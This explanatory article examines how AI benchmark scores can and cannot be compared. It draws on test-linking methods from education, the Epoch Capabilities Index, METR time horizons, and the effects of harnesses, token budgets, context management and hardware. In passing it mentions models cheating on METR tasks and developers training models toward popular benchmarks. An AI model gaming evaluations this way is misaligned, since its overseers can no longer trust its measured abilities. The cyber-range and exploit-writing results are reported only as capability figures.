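Some evaluators use a unit that has meaning outside the test. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported "time horizons", which measure tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Minutes are easier to interpret than percentage points because a minute is the same length in every test.

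The estimates still depend on the tasks. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure that model's limit. Without the token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

### Two real cases

SWE-Bench Pro and the older SWE-bench Verified are very similar benchmarks: both use unit tests to grade patches to real programs. Yet when Scale AI launched Pro in 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that the leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% on Verified. A score of 40% would have put a model far behind the leaders on Verified but well ahead of them on Pro.

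Harder tasks probably explain much of the gap, since Pro leaves out the smallest changes. But the launch scores also came from runs with tight limits. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 25.9% with a cap of 50 turns and $2, and 41.8% with looser limits. Loosening the limits therefore cut its distance from 70% by about 16 points, leaving a gap of at least 28. The whole fall from 70% to 23% thus overstates how much harder Pro's tasks are.

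GPT-5.5's results on two cyber ranges are further apart. Its system card reports that it passed 93.33% of scenarios on OpenAI's range, under the any-of-16 rule, and completed UK AISI's attack in one run in ten. GPT-5.4 passed 73.33% of OpenAI's scenarios and never completed UK AISI's attack. Ranking the raw percentages would put GPT-5.4's 73% far above GPT-5.5's 10%, although GPT-5.5 did better on both ranges.

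AISI's own May 2026 post reports that GPT-5.5 completed three of ten runs, more than either figure reported earlier. AISI doesn't explain the change. The post mentions a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of a model), but that checkpoint was of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI may have tested a different version of GPT-5.5 or changed its settings.

Chance is another possible explanation. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 20%, it would complete one run or none in about 38% of ten-attempt tests, and three or more in about 32%, so the same model could easily get either result. Even the highest figure, 30%, is well below GPT-5.4's 73% on OpenAI's range, so ranking the models by raw percentage would still put them in the wrong order.

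### When a low score shows a weakness

A low score shows a weakness only in relation to some reference on the same test, such as human results, other models' scores or a threshold that the evaluator set in advance. For example, a model that gets more than half the questions about laboratory work wrong might still do better than people on the same questions.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 compares the model's biology scores with references of this kind:

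| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reference | Basis of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 31% | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.0% | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 43.5% | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists |
| Protein binding prediction | 7.6% | 30% | Expert survey and the judgment of OpenAI's own specialists |

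TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA Open-Ended both test whether a model can find what went wrong in a lab procedure. Sol scored 48.0% on one, well above that test's expert reference, and 43.5% on the other, well below its reference. Only the 43.5% is evidence of a weakness, at least by the standard OpenAI chose.

The references are uncertain. The 80th percentile of twelve people depends heavily on how two or three of them did. Thresholds based on judgment are even more open to dispute, and they are of little use if the evaluator chooses them after seeing the model's score.

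SWE-Bench Pro has no human success rate, so the 23% that a model scored at its launch couldn't show that models were worse than professional programmers. That score was close to the best among models tested under the same limits.

Test conditions also matter, since a model may fail a task only because it ran out of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, from the usual one million tokens to ten million, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. The token limit therefore accounted for some of the apparent weakness in mathematics.

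### Comparing the order of models

Percentages from different tests are still useful if the reader ranks the models within each test, under matching conditions, and then checks whether the rankings agree. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on both cyber ranges, on CyScenarioBench, and on the institute's shorter expert-level tasks, where it led by 66.7% to 52.4% in single attempts. The margins of error on the expert-level tasks overlap, so that result alone would be weak evidence. But the four tests come from three organisations, and together their results are good evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking than GPT-5.4.

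These two tests don't settle how GPT-5.4 compares with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, the older model, leads by one scenario on OpenAI's range. Neither model completed the institute's attack, so that test was too hard to rank them.

Agreement between tests means more when the tests have little in common. The five models in OpenAI's comparison rank in the same order on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard, but this is weak confirmation because the Hard version is a selection from the main benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues offer broader evidence from six benchmarks, in fields from hacking to medicine. They found that the newer models could solve a larger share of the tasks on every benchmark.

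Two tests sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders. GPT-5 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench (57.7 to 56.5) but much lower on HealthBench Professional (46.2 to 51.8). The small gap on HealthBench may be noise, or GPT-5.5 may have improved mainly at the work clinicians do, which HealthBench Professional tests.

Two tests can rank the same models differently without either test being wrong. Suppose the invented example included an erratic third model that solved 70% of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. It would score 66% on A, behind both of the others, and 54% on B, ahead of both. The strong model would be the better choice for mostly easy work, and the erratic one for mostly hard work.

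## How scores from different tests can be put on one scale

Educators faced this problem before AI benchmarks existed. In 1997 President Clinton proposed new national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that statistically linking existing tests might make their results comparable without new tests. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government, whether such links were feasible.

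### Equating and weaker links

Equating is the strictest kind of link between tests. It lets a score on one form of a test be used in place of a score on another. The SAT, an American college-admissions exam, has a different form at each major sitting, and equating makes a 600 mean much the same on all of them. According to the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), equated forms must follow the same blueprint, be about equally difficult and reliable, serve the same purpose, and be taken under the same conditions.

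Linear equating matches the average and the spread of the two forms. If form A has mean m_A and standard deviation s_A, and form B has m_B and s_B, then a score of x on A is equivalent to

m_B + (s_B / s_A)(x − m_A)

on B. Suppose A has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. A student with 70 on A is one standard deviation above average, which is 58 on B. The formula would also convert reading scores into mathematics scores, but the converted scores wouldn't show how good anyone was at mathematics.

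Two forms of a test should be equally reliable so that students have no reason to prefer one. A weak student could otherwise choose the less reliable form, whose larger margin of error gives a better chance of a score well above their ability, though also of one well below it. A developer with a weak model would likewise have a reason to choose a test with 11 tasks over one with 731.

Weaker kinds of link have looser requirements. Calibration connects tests of the same material that differ in length or level, such as a short screening test and the full version. Projection predicts a score on one test from a score on another, and the two needn't measure the same thing. However, reversing a projection doesn't recover the original score. When Virginia changed its school tests, the old and new mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81. A student one standard deviation above average on the first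 test would have a predicted score 0.81 standard deviations above average on the second. Projecting that score back to the first test gives 0.66, not the original 1. Moderation, the weakest kind, matches the score distributions of different groups on different tests and supports only very general comparisons.

A link also has to hold for every group of test takers. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight reading tests with reasonable accuracy. The links were similar for boys and girls but differed between racial groups. The study was also obsolete when it was released because the tests had changed. A later link between North Carolina's mathematics test and the national assessment predicted state averages well, but it needed separate adjustments for ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for predicting individual scores.

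Links between tests can also become less accurate over time. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on the national assessment, probably because teaching moved closer to what the state tests covered. An old conversion table would then overstate how well students would do on the national assessment. AI developers could cause the same problem by training their models towards a popular benchmark.

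*Uncommon Measures*, a 1999 National Research Council report, concluded that putting all the state and commercial tests on a single scale was not feasible. It found that linking fewer tests wouldn't necessarily help unless they were very similar. It accepted that some pairs of tests could be linked under limited conditions, for some purposes but not others.

AI benchmarks differ from one another far more than those school tests did. Almost no two qualify for equating by the council's standard, though the public and held-out parts of SWE-Bench Pro may come close. One advantage for AI researchers is that a model can take dozens of tests without getting tired.

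### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The paper treats a whole benchmark roughly as if it were one question. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covered 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

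The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Solving for C gives

C = D + (1/a) ln(s / (1 − s))

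where s is the score as a fraction.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. One model scores 73% on the benchmark with D = 0, and since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, its capability is about 1. Another model scores 27% on the benchmark with D = 3. The logarithm is now about −1, so its capability is about 3 − 1 = 2, which is higher than the first model's despite the much lower score. If the models swapped tests, the formula predicts that the first would score about 12% on the harder benchmark and the second about 88% on the easier one.

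The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning test, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published index.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

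A model that improves from 145 to 150 on the common scale gains 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. Someone comparing the two gains would wrongly conclude that the model had improved much more at ARC-AGI's puzzles.

#### Why some models must take both tests

The example above assumed that the difficulties were known. In practice, Ho and colleagues have to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best reproduce the published scores. This requires some models to have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose a third model scored 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the model's capability is about 3 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's, so the hard benchmark must be about 3 units harder.

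If no model had taken both benchmarks, the gap between their difficulties could be anything. Adding 10 to the hard benchmark's difficulty, and to the capability of every model that took it, would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so we couldn't tell from the data which group of models was better.

One shared model is enough to link two benchmarks only if the slopes are known. Otherwise the second benchmark has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope, and the link needs at least two shared models with different scores. Errors in those scores affect every comparison that relies on the link, so more shared models are better. Even after leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

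#### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change the result. Dividing every C and D by a number and multiplying every slope by that number doesn't change it either. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

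Ratios between scores on such a scale are meaningless. GPT-5 scores about 1.5 times as high as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the paper, but only 1.15 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published index. Differences are more useful. A 10-point lead on the index, for example, is half the distance between the two reference models.

Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly when new results arrive, even if none of them are for that model. The current method gives a 90% interval for every model except the two reference models, whose values are fixed by definition.

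Two indexes built with the same method can still have different scales. Anthropic's internal version of a public index uses mostly Anthropic's own benchmarks. Its values aren't directly comparable with the public ones because the two datasets overlap too little, according to *Epoch AI*, hugobowne's page of notes on the organisation.

### Weighted averages

A simpler method is to take a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25% of the total. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives Mistral Large 4 scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which average to 26.

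Anyone can check that calculation. Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself, so conditions vary less between models than in a collection of published scores. But choosing the weights takes judgment. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis used weights of 30% and 20% for a slightly different set of categories. If knowledge work and general ability counted for 30% each, and coding and science for 20% each, Mistral's total would be 28.

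A plain average also doesn't adjust for difficulty, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's average. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 73 on the previous version and 50 or below on version 4.0. A model that scores 50 on version 4.0 could therefore be better than one that scored 70 on the previous version.

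Smaller updates can also change scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after upgrading the models that grade answers. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond because the test had become saturated. Totals are therefore comparable only within one version.

A linked scale also depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. Lin and Lin tested this in *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) by listing some benchmarks several times with identical scores. The copies added no information, but they moved models by an average of 1.95 places when every listing had equal weight, and 0.63 places when similar benchmarks shared their weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one of the ECI's benchmarks into two similar halves would roughly double that benchmark's influence.

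### Human working time as a unit

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, calculates time horizons like AISI's, but for mostly software-related tasks. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model has an even chance of success. The fitted curve resembles the ECI formula:

chance of success = σ(b(log H − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon and b is a slope. This method bases a task's difficulty on human working time, whereas the ECI infers it from models' scores.

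Changes to METR's tasks or statistics can alter its estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and moved the tests to different software. When METR re-estimated 14 models, their time horizons changed somewhat.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the calculation that discourages extreme estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A ten-hour horizon could therefore have become an eight-hour one without any new test runs. The way METR counts attempts in which a model cheats can also change the result.

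METR's longest tasks limit how long a time horizon it can measure. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a reported 20-hour horizon isn't clearly better than a 16-hour one.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predict METR's horizons fairly well:

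time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is some evidence that the two methods measure related things, but newer models do better on both, which would produce a correlation even if they measured quite different skills.

The formula also implies that the time horizon doubles with each additional 0.19 units of capability, so the same progress can look steady on one chart and exponential on the other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and that neither really measures capability. This is a strong objection to claims that AI progress "is" linear or exponential, but a weaker one to ranking models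 on either scale, because stretching an axis doesn't change their order.

### One number for many skills

The ECI formula gives each model a single capability score, although models have different strengths. When Ho and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with actual scores, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The formula still accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. A single score is therefore a reasonable summary of general performance, but it can overstate or understate a model's ability at a particular skill.

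The formula fits people's scores less well than models' scores. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore gave each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one. This version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better.

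It also needed more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently from the rest. The extra abilities are probably real, but there aren't yet enough scores to identify them reliably.

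Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 would be doing better on mathematics tests than its overall record suggests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no hacking tests. It is therefore a poor guide to hacking ability, and Epoch AI added 34 more tests for the hacking version, called the Cyber ECI. The separate indexes can't show which field is advancing fastest, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

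### Scores from mixed conditions

Ho and colleagues note that the results Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally don't come from the same harness for every model. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit that bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are flattering.

Linking can still work when a test has an unusual counting rule, as long as the rule applies to every model. OpenAI counts a pass on its cyber range if any of 16 attempts succeeds, which makes the range easier to pass, so the calculation assigns it a lower difficulty. But if one model gets 16 attempts and another gets one, the extra attempts inflate the first model's estimated capability. OpenAI changed the setup of its hacking challenges between older and newer models, so the Cyber ECI treats them as two separate benchmarks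 to avoid this kind of problem.

Mismatched test conditions can have a large effect. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%. That gap would change the capability implied by the score by about 2 ECI points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and about 5 on one with WeirdML's. Other results for the same model would reduce the error, but they might also be flawed. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks and found conflicting test conditions within 38 of them.

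### Scores near the ceiling

A score near 0% or 100% is an imprecise measure of capability, because models of very different ability can all get nearly the same result. In a toy calculation based on Epoch AI's public code, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

The range is about five times as wide because the curve flattens near the top. Its steepness at a score of s is

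a × s(1 − s)

which is 0.25a at 50% and 0.0475a at 95%. The same random variation in the score therefore covers about five times as much capability.

This probably overstates the loss, because the calculation assumes that scores vary by the same amount everywhere on the scale, when in practice they vary less near the ends. Epoch AI's current method assumes variation proportional to the square root of s(1 − s), which would still make the range at 95% about 2.3 times as wide as at 50%.

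Saturated tests can hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview looked similar partly because many of the first tests were nearly saturated and some results came from an early version of Mythos. Harder tests, including ExploitGym, later showed that the released version was well ahead at writing exploits. Epoch AI estimates that it was seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, which supports a lead but leaves its size uncertain.

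The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the required attack in the default setting, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.7% would become about 52% on that scale if OpenAI used the same tasks and settings.

When nearly every model scores close to zero on a very hard test, the scores provide little evidence of how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

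### A lone CVE-Bench score and a lone BrowseComp score

Suppose model X's only published score is 60% on CVE-Bench and model Y's is 60% on BrowseComp. Ranking the models by capability would require knowing the difficulty and slope of both benchmarks on the same scale. Ho and colleagues included neither benchmark in their set.

All of the Cyber ECI's CVE-Bench results come from OpenAI's system cards, so the link between CVE-Bench and other hacking tests depends entirely on OpenAI's models. If those models are unusually good at attacking web applications, CVE-Bench's estimated difficulty will be too low for other developers' models. The reading tests had a similar weakness, because links that worked for one group of students failed for another.

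OpenAI has also published BrowseComp scores, so a reader could use its models to link the two benchmarks and calculate a capability for X and for Y, but each estimate would be based on a single score. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model in the general index, and at least two results in a field for a separate index.

The calculation would also assume that hacking and web research depend on the same ability. If X specialized in hacking, its CVE-Bench score would overstate its general capability, and it could rank above Y while being much worse at research. To find out which model is better at hacking, someone would have to test Y on hacking.

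## How the harness and compute budget change a score on the same test

Two models' scores on the same benchmark share a scale, but they still depend on how each evaluator ran the test, and sometimes even the models' ranking changes. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports its tests on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues. CAIS ran every model in the same plain harness, Terminus-2, which lets a model type commands into a terminal and supplies no other tools. To check its setup, CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Scale AI's leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro has results for two of the same models in another plain harness, mini-swe-agent.

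| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Scale AI, mini-swe-agent | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | – | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | – | 52.4% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points with the Terminus-2 harness, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures and by 7.2 points on Scale's leaderboard.

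A plain harness, which lacks special tools, may handicap OpenAI's models, but that can't be the whole explanation. The models all did better in Codex, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.4 scored higher with mini-swe-agent, which is also a plain harness, than in OpenAI's own test.

The two evaluations differed in other ways. CAIS hid each program's change history and blocked access to GitHub so that models couldn't look up the real fix, and Scale may not have done the same. CAIS stopped each attempt after 100 minutes, whereas Scale allowed 250 turns. The unit tests may also have differed, because Scale removed some in February 2026. Neither organisation varied these things one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is unknown, and chance may account for part of it.

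The choice of harness also changes how OpenAI's models compare with one another. GPT-5.4 nano is 13.1 points behind the full model with Terminus-2 but only 2.6 behind with Codex. Someone deciding whether the smaller model is good enough could reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they read.

### Turn limits, cost caps and reasoning effort

GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 41.78% with no change to the model. The lower score comes from early runs capped at 50 turns and $2, and the higher one from runs in which Scale allowed 250 turns and set no cost cap. A turn is one round in which the model issues a command and reads the result. Under the 50-turn cap, a model that needs 60 turns to read the code, edit four files and run the tests fails even if its plan is good.

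The two scores also differ in reasoning effort, which was medium for the 23.3% and high for the 41.78%. Deng and colleagues got 25.9% at high effort under the tight limits, so the extra effort added only 2.6 points there. That leaves about 16 points to be explained by differences other than the harness, which was SWE-agent for both scores.

The looser limits probably account for at least 10 of the 16 points, but may not account for all of them. In an interim list of results, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 at high effort 36.30%, also with 250 turns and no cost cap. The Claude scores on that list barely changed afterwards, but GPT-5's rose by 5.5 points to 41.78%. Scale had labelled the results as initial runs and may have repeated GPT-5's test or fixed a fault in it. The number of turns is also uncertain, because the paper gives a maximum of 50 for all models, while the leaderboard gives 250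 for the same 41.78% score.

The lower score also appears in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. It doesn't name the models or the harnesses, but the 23.3% matches GPT-5's score under the tight limits, and the 80.3% matches a score that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested* reports that Anthropic measured that score with its own harness. The 80.3% is therefore almost certainly vendor-reported, and the two scores come from different evaluators, harnesses and budgets.

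GPT-5 gained 18.5 of those 57 points when Scale changed the test conditions. The rise would be 38.5 points if measured from 41.78% instead. That is still large, but it also compares a score from Scale's harness with one from Anthropic's.

A larger budget doesn't always raise a score much. In the token-limit experiments described earlier, extra tokens helped considerably on FrontierMath but hardly at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where the budget was already large. A limit matters most when it stops attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

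### Context management

A model can only use the text that the harness gives it at each step, called its context. Long tasks produce more text than fits, so the harness has to drop or summarise some of it. The largest measured effects of this choice come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

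ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested both on its semi-private games:

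| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Gap in points | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
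| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The often-quoted scores are Astra's best on each harness, 62.7% on the Standard harness at max effort and 99.9% on the adapter at high effort. At the same effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 at low. Moving from low to max effort adds 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one on the adapter, where every score is already near 100%. Any claim about how much reasoning effort helps Astra therefore needs to include the harness.

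The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. OpenAI had found a likely reason in July while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol lost its early observations.

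OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI published only the combined effect on the score, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the general finding credible.

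Press reports soon compared scores obtained under different conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores also come from different sets of games. Sol's is for the public games, and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. Even with the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%).

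### Tools, prompts and helper agents

Even harnesses that offer the same tools can describe them differently or follow different rules for reading the model's commands. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a harness whose prompt of about 200 words only specifies the output format with one whose prompt of about 2,000 words includes worked examples and a planning procedure. Some harnesses accept a command with a misplaced comma, while stricter ones count it as a failure, so a model with untidy formatting would lose points only on the stricter ones.

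Tools can change the task. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Some harnesses add a second agent that does part of the work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which a helper agent that searches the code added 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures come from Morph, which sells the helper, so they need independent confirmation. The same source reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on Scale's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

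Scores can differ much more when a harness suits the task badly. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with a harness built for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four harness modes that came with the same benchmark. Changing the mode moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one mode and came last of three models in another. Each combination of model and mode was tested on only 15 tasks, so the largest change is equivalent to four tasks. The experiment shows that changing a benchmark's own settings can change how models rank, but it's weak evidence about which model is better in which mode.

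Multiple-choice tests need no tools, and the evidence on how much the prompt affects their scores is mixed. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 questions under 26 setups. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setup.

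The two results are compatible because Parupudi also changed how the evaluator reads an answer. Most of his setups took the answer from the model's written reply, but two took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The method of reading answers had a greater effect than the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. Four models came first under at least one setup, but two of them did so only once, one by a single question and the other by three. Evaluators usually read the written reply when testing chat models, so the 58-point range is a poor estimate of the uncertainty in most published tables.

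### Hardware and API providers

Agents run inside containers, isolated environments with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how much these resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings, from a strict limit at the benchmark's recommended level for each task to no limit.

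The unlimited setting scored 6 points higher than the strict one. Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the change in scores was within what chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, scores rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points.

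In that higher range, the extra memory let the model use methods that the strict limit ruled out. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution, while a model that codes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. A strict limit favours methods that use little memory, so two models could swap ranks if the evaluator used a machine with more memory.

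The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. By that standard, hardware alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point swing between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the two plain harnesses.

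The company that serves a model can also affect its score. Several providers often host the same open model, and when Epoch AI compared them on GPQA Diamond with everything else held constant, scores differed between providers for every model tested. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut replies off before the advertised length. One did not receive the reasoning-effort setting through an intermediary service, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Such faults affected newer models more than established ones.

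In its experiment, Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers after up to three retries. It normally makes sure no errors remain in its published scores, so the experiment shows what a careless evaluation could produce. But some provider problems are hard to spot because a shortened answer looks much like a poor one.

A developer may also offer more than one interface to its model, and the choice may affect the score. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax claims its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer, through MiniMax's own interface than through the common one. OpenAI says its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. Both figures come from vendors, but they are consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where access to stored reasoning made a large difference.

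### Separating the model from the harness

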